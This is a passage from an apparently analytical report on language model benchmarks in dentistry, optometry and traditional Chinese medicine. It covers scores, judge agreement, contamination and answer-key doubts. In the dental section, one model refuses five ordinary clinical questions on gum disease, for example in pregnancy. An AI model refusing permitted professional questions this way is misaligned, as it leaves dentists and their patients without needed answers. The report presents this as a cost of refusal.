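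GPT-5.2 got 29 of the 30 right, or 96.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 93.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.0%. The open-weight models did worse, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 70.0% and Llama 4 Maverick at 46.7%.

Thirty questions are too few to rank the best models. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 100% for GPT-5.2, and a standard formula for small samples gives 83% to 99%. But the gap between the leading group and Llama 4 Maverick is much too large to be due to chance.

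Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%, mainly because it refused five questions. Four were about gum disease in connection with diabetes, pregnancy, smoking and Alzheimer's disease, and the fifth was about the tissue around implants. It answered 24 of the other 25 correctly, but such refusals could leave a dentist treating a pregnant patient without a needed answer.

The scores also depended on the judge. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models being tested. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 marked the same answers, they agreed with Claude on 81.7% and 83.8% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.51 and 0.52. Both were stricter than Claude overall. GPT-5.5 gave its own answers 76.7%, almost 17 points below the 93.3% Claude had given them, so a model judge doesn't always favour its own answers.

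This agreement is much lower than the 98% that GlobalDentBench reports between its judge and dentists, but the two figures are compatible. GlobalDentBench measures agreement on single points, while the lower figure measures agreement on all-or-nothing verdicts, which one disputed requirement can reverse. If each question had five requirements and two judges agreed on 96% of requirements, they would agree on all five in about 82% of answers. A harm grade is also an overall verdict, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how reliable GlobalDentBench's harm grades are.

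### How such different scores can coexist

| Test | Questions | What earns credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalDentBench, multiple choice | 3,679 | The right option | 81.34%, mean of 12 models |
| GlobalDentBench, short answers | 3,709 | Agreement with a textbook answer | 64.53%, mean of 12 models |
| GlobalDentBench, cases | 1,590 | Each of five points from a case report | 22.34%, mean of 12 models |
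| Gum disease in-service examination | 331 | The right option | 78% to 87% |
| Clinician-reviewed questions | 30 | Every required point and no listed error | 46.7% to 96.7% |

The choice of models explains only a little of the gap between the two tests' scores. GlobalDentBench's figures are averages that include weaker models, while 96.7% is the best of eight results. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.0% on the 30 questions and 63.27% overall on GlobalDentBench.

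The source of the questions matters more. The 30 questions ask about published guidelines, which are widely available and describe what to do for most patients. Journals often publish case reports because the usual advice was not enough. A model that answers guideline questions well can still have trouble with a patient who has a dead nerve, a deep gum pocket and a bad denture at the same time. *Large AI Models in Dental Healthcare*, a review by Helali, Abu Nada and colleagues (2026), includes a similar contrast in root canal treatment. GPT-4o answered 82.5% of open-ended questions correctly in one study, and 95.0% in another that took its questions directly from guideline statements.

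The marking schemes also differ. A specialist wrote the requirements for the 30 questions to capture what a dentist needs to know. A program produced GlobalDentBench's key points by summarising what had happened to a patient, and some of them concern events that the question doesn't mention. The 30 questions were marked under a stricter all-or-nothing rule, which should have lowered scores, so the models' high marks on them are good evidence that they know common guidelines.

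Wording can change a model's accuracy even when the diseases are the same. In a study that Helali and colleagues summarise, GPT-4's accuracy on diseases of the mouth and jaw fell from 80.18% to 61.80% when the descriptions were not in standard form. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do better, but real clinical notes are rarely in standard form.

The small test is also easier to check. Teixeira Barbosa and colleagues published all the questions, answers and verdicts, so another dentist can dispute a particular verdict. Zhao and colleagues made their code public but restrict access to the texts behind GlobalDentBench for copyright reasons.

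A dentist who asks a leading model what a guideline recommends can reasonably expect a good answer most of the time. For a complicated patient, neither 96.7% nor 22.34% is a usable estimate of the chance that the advice is right. Getting a usable estimate would require giving dentists and models the same cases and having other dentists mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

Both tests do show the danger of errors about drugs. In the 30-question test, Llama 4 Maverick got none of the five pharmacology questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got three. Some models still suggested clindamycin as an alternative antibiotic for preventing heart infection, although the American Heart Association stopped recommending it in 2021. Others told dentists to alter a patient's dose of blood thinner before a routine extraction without consulting anyone. These answers were often fluent and detailed,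 so a dentist who doesn't know the current guideline would have little reason to doubt them.

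## Optometry: a small evidence base beside a large one for ophthalmology

Researchers have asked language models thousands of questions about eyes, but most of those questions were written or collected for ophthalmologists. Tests of optometry itself are few and small. GPT-4's score of 64% in optometry on EMPEC came from only 78 questions, and the most detailed study of written optometry answers used five.

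### Five questions from an optometry school

Yoshioka, Honson and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions*, gave three OpenAI models long-answer questions used in teaching at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney:

- The dispensing question asked for frames and lenses to suit a patient's sight and way of life.
- The clinical communication question combined a calculation of the nearest and farthest points of clear sight with a judgement about what to ask the patient.
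- The binocular vision question asked for a diagnosis, from clinical measurements, of a problem in using the two eyes together.
- One question on eye disease was about why scans can mislead when a very short-sighted person may have glaucoma.
- The other described an elderly woman who seemed to have wet macular degeneration, which damages central vision, and asked for a diagnosis and a plan.

Each model answered every question at least six times, in a new chat each time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered in 2023, and o1 in January 2025. For each question, one researcher marked all the answers against a rubric, with a pass mark of 50%. The table gives the median marks as percentages.

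| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing | 65.0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Clinical communication | 35.7 | 69.6 | 86.7 |
| Binocular vision | 67.3 | 72.9 | 85.3 |
| Eye disease: imaging | 57.1 | 57.1 | 89.3 |
| Eye disease: diagnosis and management | 58.8 | 75.3 | 89.4 |

The reasoning model o1 did best on every question, and none of its answers scored below 71%. Yoshioka and colleagues conclude that performance varies between sub-fields, but most sub-fields had only one question. Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but it doesn't show how the model would do on the rest of the subject. The median of 100% for o1 in dispensing, for example, comes from answers about one patient.

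The marking was also generous, because the rubric had no deductions for wrong statements. All 19 answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to the dispensing question contained at least one error, yet GPT-4's median mark was 77.5%. The researchers counted irrelevant advice and material outside the course as errors, so not all of the errors were false statements. But some answers recommended a solid tint for glasses meant to be worn all the time, and others recommended a high-index material, which makes strong lenses thinner, for a weak prescription. The researchers found no such errors in o1's answers.

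In the case of the elderly woman, the most likely diagnosis was polypoidal choroidal vasculopathy, a disease of the blood vessels beneath the retina that resembles wet macular degeneration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 missed it in all but one of their answers. Answers that missed it could still earn good marks, because an optometrist would manage the two conditions in much the same way. Yoshioka and colleagues note that the same answer from an ophthalmology student should score lower. A mark given by the standards of one profession therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the other, even when the patient is the same.

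The team also tested ChatGPT as a marker, on eight of GPT-3.5's answers to the dispensing question. The human marker's median was 62.5%, and the models' medians were 77.5% for GPT-3.5, 70% for GPT-4 and 75% for o1. Only GPT-3.5's marks differed significantly from the human's, but with eight answers only a large difference would reach significance. The disagreement was greatest over weak answers. The human's lowest mark was 45%, a fail, while none of the three models gave any answer less than 60%. Only one human marked the answers, so it is unknown how much two optometrists would have disagreed.

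### Optics questions and calculations

Refraction, the measurement of the lens a person needs, depends on optics and arithmetic. *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models in Optics and Refractive Surgery* (Attal, Shvartz and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 134 multiple-choice questions from Israel's ophthalmology board examinations. One bilingual expert had translated the questions from Hebrew into English. Forty-four questions required a calculation and 17 included an image. The table shows percentage accuracy. The two DeepSeek models are open-weight.

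| Model | All questions | Calculations | Optics | Refractive surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 73 | 76 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 70 | 76 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 51 | 64 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 59 | 65 | 77 |
| Grok-3 | 68 | 66 | 69 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64 | 52 | 60 | 74 |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest score in refractive surgery, which includes laser correction of eyesight, and the lowest on calculations. Each question had four options, so after the correction for guessing used for EMPEC above, V3 could do only about 35% of the calculations. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, scored 19 points higher on them. o1 did best on the calculations, with 37 of 44 right (95% confidence interval roughly 71% to 92%). It seemed equally good with and without arithmetic, but still got about one calculation in six wrong.

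V3's first place in refractive surgery is doubtful. The DeepSeek models could not process images, and Attal and colleagues excluded unanswered questions from the scores. The published percentages fit 43 refractive surgery questions for the other models but only 29 for DeepSeek, so V3 was probably scored on 14 fewer questions.

o3-mini scored 88% on the 17 image questions, and Grok-3 scored 35%. The researchers did not test the models on these questions without the images, so a high score may partly reflect clues in the text.

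### One wrong number in a prescription

An error in a lens calculation can ruin a pair of glasses, and it is harder to notice when the explanation is well written. A prescription for astigmatism, in which the eye needs different powers in different directions, has three parts. An invented example is −2.00 / −1.50 × 180. The first number is the sphere, the basic power in dioptres. The second is the cylinder, the extra power that corrects the astigmatism. The third is the axis, the direction, in degrees, along which the cylinder adds no power. This lens has a power of −2.00 horizontally (180°) and −3.50 vertically (90°).

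Some practitioners write the same lens with a positive cylinder. Converting it, which opticians call transposition, takes three steps:

1. Add the cylinder to the sphere: −2.00 + (−1.50) = −3.50.
2. Reverse the sign of the cylinder: −1.50 becomes +1.50.
3. Turn the axis by 90 degrees: 180 becomes 90.

The answer is −3.50 / +1.50 × 90. Suppose a model explains transposition correctly and does the first two steps, but leaves the axis at 180. Its answer, −3.50 / +1.50 × 180, looks like a normal prescription, and both powers are right. But the lens would have −3.50 horizontally and −2.00 vertically, the reverse of what the eye needs. The wearer would have 3.00 dioptres of uncorrected astigmatism, twice as much as with no glasses. Checking the average power would not reveal the mistake, because it is −2.75 in both cases.

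Models do make this kind of error. *An updated analysis of large language model performance on ophthalmology speciality examinations* (Abbas, Ong and colleagues, 2026) included one question with an image. To answer it, models had to transpose a prescription from an optical cross, a diagram of a lens's power in its two main directions. Four of the six models answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 got the axis wrong. DeepSeek V3 worked out the right prescription in its reasoning but didn't choose the matching option, so its mark understated its ability to calculate.

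### Good explanations of unusable contact lenses

Orthokeratology lenses are rigid contact lenses that a short-sighted person, usually a child or teenager, wears overnight to flatten the front of the eye. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four models the measurements of 30 patients who already wore such lenses successfully. The models had to make a diagnosis, judge whether the lenses were suitable, and choose the first trial lens.

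Two ophthalmologists and a contact lens optometrist rated the complete replies without knowing which model had written them. Average quality ratings ranged from 4.11 to 4.66 out of 5, and no reply from GPT-4o or o3 received the lowest accuracy grade. The proposed lenses were much worse than these ratings suggest. On the first attempt, o3 proposed at least one value outside the manufacturer's range 37% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o, 73% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

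These rates fell to between 0% and 7% after a prompt stating only that some values were incorrect, but someone had to know that the values were wrong before sending that prompt. Some of the corrected lenses combined values that the trial set did not offer. After a further correction, only o3 had none of these errors left.

The largest errors were in the base curve, the radius of the central part of the lens. The usual rule is to take the flattest curvature of the cornea in dioptres, subtract the amount of short-sightedness and a further 0.50, and divide 337.5 by the result. For the average measurements in this group, that gives 337.5 / (42.60 − 2.31 − 0.50), or about 8.5 mm. Han and colleagues found that some replies left out the short-sightedness. That would give 8.0 mm, which is also GPT-4.1's median. The doctors' median first choice was 8.6 mm.

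GPT-4.1's base curve was within two steps (0.2 mm) of the final lens in 10.7% of cases, compared with 86.7% for the doctors' first choices. This comparison favours the doctors, because the same doctor chose both the first and the final lens for each patient. Doctors also depart from the rule on purpose to strengthen the treatment, so not every difference between a model and a doctor was the model's mistake. A value outside the manufacturer's range is still wrong, however. The manufacturer already supplies a sliding card and an app for choosing a first lens quickly.

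### What the ophthalmology results cover

Ophthalmology has a far larger evidence base. *Bridging Gaps in Ophthalmology Education Through Large Language Models* (Gholami, Wilson and colleagues) used 3,357 questions in a single study. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 187 studies published up to November 2024. Of these, 32 focused on the retina and 20 on glaucoma, but only six on clinical optics and the rehabilitation of people with poor sight. Just 19 used images, and four tested a model in a real clinic.

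Language models now score very high on ophthalmology examinations. Abbas and colleagues tested models on 93 sample questions for the British specialist examination. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.0% correctly in basic sciences and 90.7% in the clinical part. The best human candidates in recent sittings scored 85.0% and 84.2%, though on different questions. The sample questions date from 2016 and are freely available, so the models may have scored higher because they saw them in training. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 96.5% on 260 questions behind a paywall, and prior exposure is less likely to explain that result.

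*OphthBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 models on 591 questions based on the work of a Chinese eye hospital rather than a single examination. The questions covered education, triage, diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. The models earned roughly 70% of the available marks, and most of the leading ones were Chinese. The ranking uses a different scale, on which the best result for each task under the more elaborate prompts counts as 90. Its figures are therefore not percentages of correct answers, and a model could score 90 on a task that every model did badly.

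These results are relevant to part of an optometrist's work, because optometrists look for glaucoma, diabetic damage to the retina and macular degeneration, and decide who needs to see an ophthalmologist and how soon. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on 40 written descriptions of eye emergencies, and they diagnosed between 80% and 87.5% correctly. This is useful evidence about referral, although patients rarely arrive with a written summary of their symptoms.

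In the study by Abbas and colleagues, all six models chose the wrong next step for a patient whom an optometrist could easily be the first to see. The patient had a family history of glaucoma, raised pressure in both eyes, reduced vision and a wasted optic nerve. The models chose pressure-lowering eye drops. The correct next step was a brain scan, because the findings did not fit glaucoma and something might have been pressing on the nerve.

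Ophthalmology results are much weaker evidence of how models perform in the rest of optometry. In a refraction, the optometrist changes lenses in front of the patient's eyes and interprets the replies, and no multiple-choice question reproduces that. Dispensing includes measuring the face, choosing a lens design and working out why someone can't get used to new varifocals. Fitting contact lenses requires judging how a lens moves and sits on the eye. Optometrists' work on binocular vision overlaps with ophthalmologists' work on squints, and is closer to the content of Japan's orthoptist examination, which one benchmark mislabels as optometry. But neither covers the exercises and prisms that an optometrist might choose for tired eyes.

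Even the topic "refractive error" can be misleading, because two studies related to it don't show whether a model can prescribe glasses. *Evaluating the competence of large language models in ophthalmology clinical practice* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes eight questions on refractive error among its 50 clinical questions, but they are based on Chinese ophthalmology guidelines. In *ChatGPT-4o and OpenAI-o1* (Wallerstein, Ramnawaz and Gauvin, 2025), o1 scored 91.2% on 228 questions, all about refractive surgery.

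### No optometry examination results for 2026 models

No model released in 2026 appears to have a published optometry board examination result. The orthokeratology study came out in February 2026, but its newest models date from the first half of 2025. *Accuracy and Effectiveness of AI-Powered Systems in Patient Counseling, Education, and Management* (Alharbi, Alharbi et al., 2026) reviewed 39 studies of AI for patients in "optometry and related eye-care settings", published up to May 2026. Most concern eye diseases such as glaucoma and cataract, and many judge the text of the answers without checking whether patients understood or followed them. The review excluded studies that only used examinations.

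Image tests have the same bias towards disease. *A Novel Ophthalmic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses only photographs and scans of the back of the eye. A newer set of 316 questions in English and Chinese covers the cornea, uvea, glaucoma, retina and eye socket, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Reasoning prompts sharpen multimodal AI on bilingual ophthalmology exam questions* (2026). An optometry test would need other images, such as the pattern of fluorescent dye under a contact lens or the markings on a varifocal lens.

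We therefore do not know whether current frontier models would pass an optometry examination, or whether they are still weaker in optometry than in medicine. o1 did better than GPT-4o in optical calculations, so newer models probably calculate better too, but nobody has measured by how much on optometry questions. Evidence about open-weight models is even scarcer, since the UNSW and orthokeratology studies tested none. The best evidence on dispensing is one question about one patient.

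## Twenty-nine open-weight models against licensed TCM practitioners

The Taiwanese studies of traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) compared GPT-4 with only two doctors. *TCMQA*, from September 2026, includes 15,151 answers from 101 licensed practitioners. It also contains 38,279 questions from Chinese TCM licensing examinations and the results of 29 open-weight models with up to 14.8 billion parameters, many of them small enough to run on a home computer.

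Nine of the models outscored the practitioners, the best by almost 22 percentage points. But there was almost no correlation between the questions a model got wrong and the ones the practitioners got wrong, which is unusual enough to raise doubts about the data.

### The questions and the practitioners

The TCMQA team took questions from its own collection of practice examinations and from an archive of past licensing papers gathered from the web. Many existed only as PDF files, so the team used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to turn each question into a record with its text, five options and answer. A program discarded any record that lacked an answer or did not have exactly five options. About 94% of the remaining questions have one correct option, and the rest have two or more.

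Each practitioner answered 150 questions in a web application. They also labelled each question by subject, rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, and could report a fault. All comparisons with the models use the 4,801 questions that were each answered independently by three practitioners.

The team combined the three practitioners' answers by majority vote, counting a question as correct if at least two of them got it right. All three were right on 1,696 questions and exactly two on 1,422, for a total of 3,118 out of 4,801, or 64.94%. The average practitioner scored 62.5% on these questions. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have scored about 68%. The actual gain was smaller because the practitioners tended to miss the same questions.

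These scores are low for licensed practitioners, as the official pass mark is 60, according to *TCM-Eval*, the benchmark of mainland China's TCM examinations. One likely reason is that the practitioners rushed. They spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question, including the time for the label and the rating. The examination allows 48 seconds per question, based on 150 questions to a paper and the two-hour session for TCM practitioners given in a city health commission's notice to candidates in Anhui province (宣城市卫生健康委员会, *2022年国家医师资格考试医学综合考试安徽考区考生须知*, 2022). The practitioners also spent only slightly longer on the questions they rated hardest (23.6 seconds) than on those they rated easiest (20.3 seconds), although their accuracy was 40.4% on the hardest and 74.7% on the easiest.

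Another possible reason is that some of them trained outside mainland China. The team doesn't report where they got their licences, but the application's buttons and subject labels are in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not on the mainland. Practitioners from outside the mainland would have had little reason to know its health regulations, and regulation was the group's weakest subject, at 50.9%. The 64.94% is best read as the score of licensed practitioners answering in a hurry, and candidates who had revised for the examination would probably do better.

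### Two ways of reading an answer

The team read each model's answer in two ways. In the first, the model wrote up to 16 tokens and a program collected every letter from A to E in them, so a reply containing A and C counted as the answer "A and C". The published scores use this method and, for every question, count an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly.

The second reading ignores the written reply and uses the probability that the model gave each letter as its first token. The most probable letter counts as the answer. A model can therefore get credit for the correct letter even if its reply starts with something else. This reading yields only one letter, so it can't handle questions with several correct options.

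The team does not list the scores from the second reading, so readers cannot compare the two readings to see how many marks each model lost because of how it formatted its answers. The omission matters most for the weakest Western models. If a model began its reply with the English word "Answer", a program that collects capital letters could record an A as well as the intended option. The team describes no safeguard against this, though its released code may contain one. Step-by-step reasoning raised many models' scores on the Korean examinations, but the 16-token limit left no room for it here.

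### Chinese training data and model size

The table gives the percentage accuracy of ten of the 29 models. Google makes Gemma, and the American institute Ai2 makes OLMo.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | All questions | One correct option | Several correct options | Questions the practitioners answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 77.98 | 79.51 | 54.99 | 86.38 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.6 | 75.02 | 76.66 | 50.29 | 86.73 |
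| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 | 75.02 | 77.06 | 44.30 | 81.44 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14.2 | 67.89 | 69.97 | 36.50 | 78.11 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 | 60.81 | 63.70 | 17.23 | 71.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 59.27 | 61.78 | 21.54 | 67.32 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.0 | 44.69 | 46.65 | 15.09 | 46.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2 | 39.60 | 41.03 | 18.11 | 40.93 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.7 | 26.33 | 27.27 | 12.11 | 26.37 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.3 | 18.95 | 20.20 | 0.00 | 17.93 |
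| Practitioners' vote | | | | | 64.94 |

Larger models did better within each family, but size predicted scores poorly across families. Qwen2-1.5B scored 21 points higher than Gemma-3-12B, which has eight times as many parameters. Gemma-3-12B could answer about 26% of the single-answer questions without guessing, and Qwen2-1.5B about 55%, according to the correction used for EMPEC above, adapted to five options. The OLMo-2 model with almost 14 billion parameters scored only five points higher than the one with about one billion.

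The team attributes Qwen's results to Alibaba training it on far more Chinese text. This is probably right, but the team did not measure any developer's training data. Its nine "families" are generations of models from three developers, and Alibaba is the only Chinese one, so the test can't separate the effect of Chinese text from everything else Alibaba does differently. All nine models that scored above the practitioners are Qwen models, but this is less striking because the team tested no other Chinese developer's models.

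*TCM-Eval* included many more developers, and its results support the explanation. Nine Chinese companies had a model that scored above 85%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored about 74%. (The claim in its text, given above with the Taiwanese results, that both OpenAI models did worse than Qwen3-8B is wrong. Its own table has Qwen3-8B at 66.45%.)

A closer comparison is between two models that DeepSeek made by giving existing open-weight models the same extra training in reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model built on Qwen scored 75.60%, while the 70-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama scored 57.54%. A Chinese base model does not guarantee a high score, however. A seven-billion-parameter model in the same series, built on a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, scored only 31.25%.

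*TCM-Eval* provides the most direct evidence by changing a model's training data while keeping its size the same. Training DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter version of Llama on questions from TCM textbooks and mock examinations raised its score from 28.74% to 77.35%. Some of the gain must come from examination practice, since mock examinations resemble the real one, but a small Western model can evidently hold much more of this material than it normally learns. Size also helps, as the ordinary versions of Llama scored 48.66% with eight billion parameters and 68.38% with 70 billion.

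### Questions with several correct options

Every model in *TCMQA* did worse on questions with more than one correct option. The best, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 79.51% to 54.99%. Exact match doesn't show why, so the team also calculated precision (the share of chosen options that were correct) and recall (the share of correct options that were chosen). Qwen2.5-14B scored above 90% on both and picked 3.4 options on average, close to the 3.5 in the answer key. Its typical mistake was one wrong or missing option. Qwen3.5-2B picked only 1.84 options on average. Most of them were correct, but it missed more than half of the correct options.

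Partial credit can be misleading. Since 3.5 of the five options are correct on average, ticking all five gives a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%. The F1 score, which combines the two, would be about 82%. Gemma-3-12B scored 77.8% and OLMo-2-13B 73.6%, so both would have done better by ticking everything. For a question such as which herbs a pregnant woman must avoid, leaving out one herb may be dangerous, so exact match is the more sensible rule.

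### Errors that hardly overlap

Qwen2-7B answered 86.73% of the shared questions correctly, and the practitioners 64.94%. If the model simply knew more of the same material, it would get nearly everything right that the practitioners did. If the two sets of results were unrelated, the share that both got right would be the product of the two scores: 0.8673 × 0.6494 = 0.563, or 56.3%. The same calculation works for the other outcomes:

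| Outcome | Expected if unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Only Qwen2-7B right | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| Only the practitioners right | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Neither right | 4.7% | 4.8% |

The observed figures are almost exactly what would be expected if the model's results and the practitioners' results were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used for the dental judges, is about 0.01. It could have been as high as 0.44 if the model had got right everything that the practitioners got right. For all 29 models, kappa was between −0.017 and 0.023.

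The 8.4% of questions that only the practitioners got right amounts to about 400. This share ranges from 53% for the weakest model to 8% for the best, and both figures follow from the models' accuracy. The weakest model got 82% of the questions wrong, and practitioners with 65% accuracy would be expected to get 65% of those right, or 53% of the total. A model with 95% accuracy, and errors unrelated to the practitioners', would leave only about 3%. The 400 questions are therefore not a fixed set that only people can answer. The team takes the share's fall to 8%, where it stops, as a sign that a single ranking hides something, but does not report what the questions are about.

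If the overlap really is this small, a practitioner and a model working together could answer 95% of the questions, provided they knew which answer to trust when they disagreed. When only one of them was right, it was the model 78% of the time, so a practitioner who overruled Qwen2-7B on this test would usually have been wrong.

Asking several models is less useful than asking a model and a person. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.06 to 0.23. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents the same tendency on general benchmarks. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer at least about twice as often as chance predicts, and models from the same developer did so most often. A patient who gets the same answer about a herb from two Qwen models therefore learns little from the second.

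### Questions that all three practitioners missed

All three practitioners got the same 616 shared questions wrong. Qwen2-7B answered 87.34% of these correctly, slightly above its average, and 86.50% of the questions that all three practitioners got right. The other models' scores also differed little between the two sets. This is expected of models that score close to the guessing rate, but a model that knows a subject fairly well would normally do worse on questions that three professionals all got wrong.

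Earlier studies have also found only a weak link between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no correlation on most of the datasets it examined. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese examinations by how well candidates did and by how well models did, and found no detectable agreement between the rankings. The correlation for Qwen3.5-27B was 0.04.

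Other tests do show a link. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, also used three human judgements per item. Aya Expanse 32B, an open-weight model, solved 17.8% of the items that all three judges got wrong and 46.8% of those that all three got right. The closest comparison is *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), which gave medical licensing questions to 13 open-weight models. The correlation between whether a model answered correctly and how difficult the question was for humans was as high as 0.27, both for American physicians' questions and for physician assistants'. Even this correlation, the highest among the 13 models, is modest, but *TCMQA* tested more than twice as many models and none exceeded 0.023 on a comparable scale.

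The team argues that the practitioners' results carry real information because all three practitioners in a group so often missed the same question. If their errors were independent, this would have happened on about 254 questions, not 616. But that calculation assumes every group was equally accurate. If some groups were weak or careless, they would share many failures on ordinary questions, and there would be no reason to expect a model to do worse on those. Differences between groups are unlikely to explain the whole excess, since that would require something like half the groups averaging 38% and the other half 87%. They could explain part of it, and each practitioner's score would show how much.

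The human and model results may also have been matched to the wrong questions. There is no direct evidence of this, but it would produce the pattern the team found. Practitioners would still agree with one another, and so would the models, but agreement between the two groups would be close to zero. Model scores would also look flat across the practitioners' difficulty ratings and subject labels, and they mostly do. Practitioners scored 50.9% in regulation and 73.0% in diagnosis, while the models' accuracy hardly changed between subjects. Model scores usually vary more than that. GPT-4o's scores on two Taiwanese TCM papers differed by 24 points, and most models in *TCM-Eval* did worse in the clinical units than in the second unit.

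Two results count slightly against this explanation. Qwen2-7B scored ten points lower on the questions rated hardest than on those rated easiest, and Gemma-4-E4B scored 17.5 points lower. Only 86 questions had the hardest rating, so chance could account for much of these drops. The team has published the questions, the practitioners' responses and the models' outputs, so anyone who reads Chinese could check whether the questions labelled "acupuncture" are about acupuncture.

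Until someone does, the near-zero agreement is not a safe basis for advice about when to trust a model over a practitioner. Neither is the team's conclusion that models are furthest ahead on questions that test memory and closest to practitioners on questions that test clinical reasoning. The gap varied because the practitioners' scores varied, so the variation does not show that the models found diagnosis harder. The models' and practitioners' overall scores are less doubtful because they don't depend on matching individual questions.

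### Contamination and wrong answer keys

The *TCMQA* results contain a possible sign of contamination. The team describes the practitioners' questions as a stratified sample of the whole collection, so models should score about the same on both. OLMo-2-13B did, and Gemma-3-12B scored only 1.3 points higher on the practitioners' questions. But Qwen2-7B scored 11.7 points higher on them and Qwen2-1.5B 11.1 points higher. Chance would rarely move a score by more than 1.5 points. A lower share of questions with several correct options can't explain the gains, since Qwen2-7B scored only 76.66% on single-answer questions.

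The sample may happen to contain more of the papers that Alibaba's models were trained on. It may also just be easier, which would help models with some knowledge of TCM more than models with almost none. Qwen models have also been suspected of training on mathematics test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model given only 40% of each question's text still correctly answered 41.2% of the questions in a public benchmark.

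New questions are a better test, and TCM professionals wrote 600 for *TCM-Eval* in the style of the official examination. Kimi-K2, a large Chinese model, scored between 92% and 98% on each year's past papers but 79.70% on the new questions, which suggests that its training data included many of the old ones. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the new questions than overall (68.17% against 66.45%), and Qwen3-14B did three points worse. This makes it unlikely that most of small Qwen models' TCM scores come from memorised papers, although the Qwen models that led in *TCMQA* were different ones.

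Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used another method, which needs no new questions. They showed 14 models only the answer options from three medical benchmarks and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, yet their accuracy held up on the rest. Nobody seems to have tried this on *TCMQA*.

Some answer keys could also be wrong. Qwen2.5-14B, which converted the questions, may have misread an answer or supplied one where the source had none, and the filtering program checked only that an answer was present. The practitioners saw 5,250 of the questions, so nobody in the study checked the other 86%. The team writes that it excluded questions the practitioners reported as faulty, but doesn't say how many. The 5,250 questions are exactly 35 blocks of 150, and the 4,801 are one more than 32 blocks, so either the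 practitioners reported almost nothing or the faulty questions are still included.

Qwen2-7B scored 87.34% on the 616 questions that all three practitioners missed. This is evidence that wrong answer keys were not the main cause of the practitioners' failures, because a well-informed model should also lose marks when the key is wrong. The inference assumes that the records match and that the model had not memorised the keys. It would help to know how often the three practitioners chose the same "wrong" option, because frequent agreement would point to faulty keys.

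Qwen2.5-14B also had the highest score on the full set. If it filled in any answers itself, it was later marked against its own answers, which could have raised its score. It did no better than Qwen2-7B on the shared questions, so any such advantage there was probably small. Using a model from another developer or having people check a few hundred records would have removed the doubt.

### Confidence

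The probabilities that the models gave to each letter also show their confidence. The team measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities. A margin of 3 means that the model gave its first choice about 20 times the probability of its second. In every family, answers with larger margins were more often right.

For each model, the team then compared the average margin on right and wrong answers. The difference was 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, although their accuracy was similar, at 78% and 75%. It was below 1 for OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-1B. Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B had the worst combination of low accuracy and high confidence in their wrong answers.

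The team concludes that a model with a small difference should not be trusted to decide when to answer, but this doesn't follow, because the models' margins are on different scales. Qwen3.5's margins all lie in a narrow range. Tripling them would triple the difference but leave the answers in the same order of certainty, so a cut-off would catch just as many errors. A fairer comparison would count how often a right answer has a larger margin than a wrong one. Neither comparison measures calibration in the strict sense.

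A clinic that runs a model on its own computers could still use the margin, for instance by sending a practitioner every question whose margin falls below a threshold. It would have to set the threshold separately for each model, using questions with known answers. Patients who use a chat application normally can't see these probabilities.

### Larger models and questions without options

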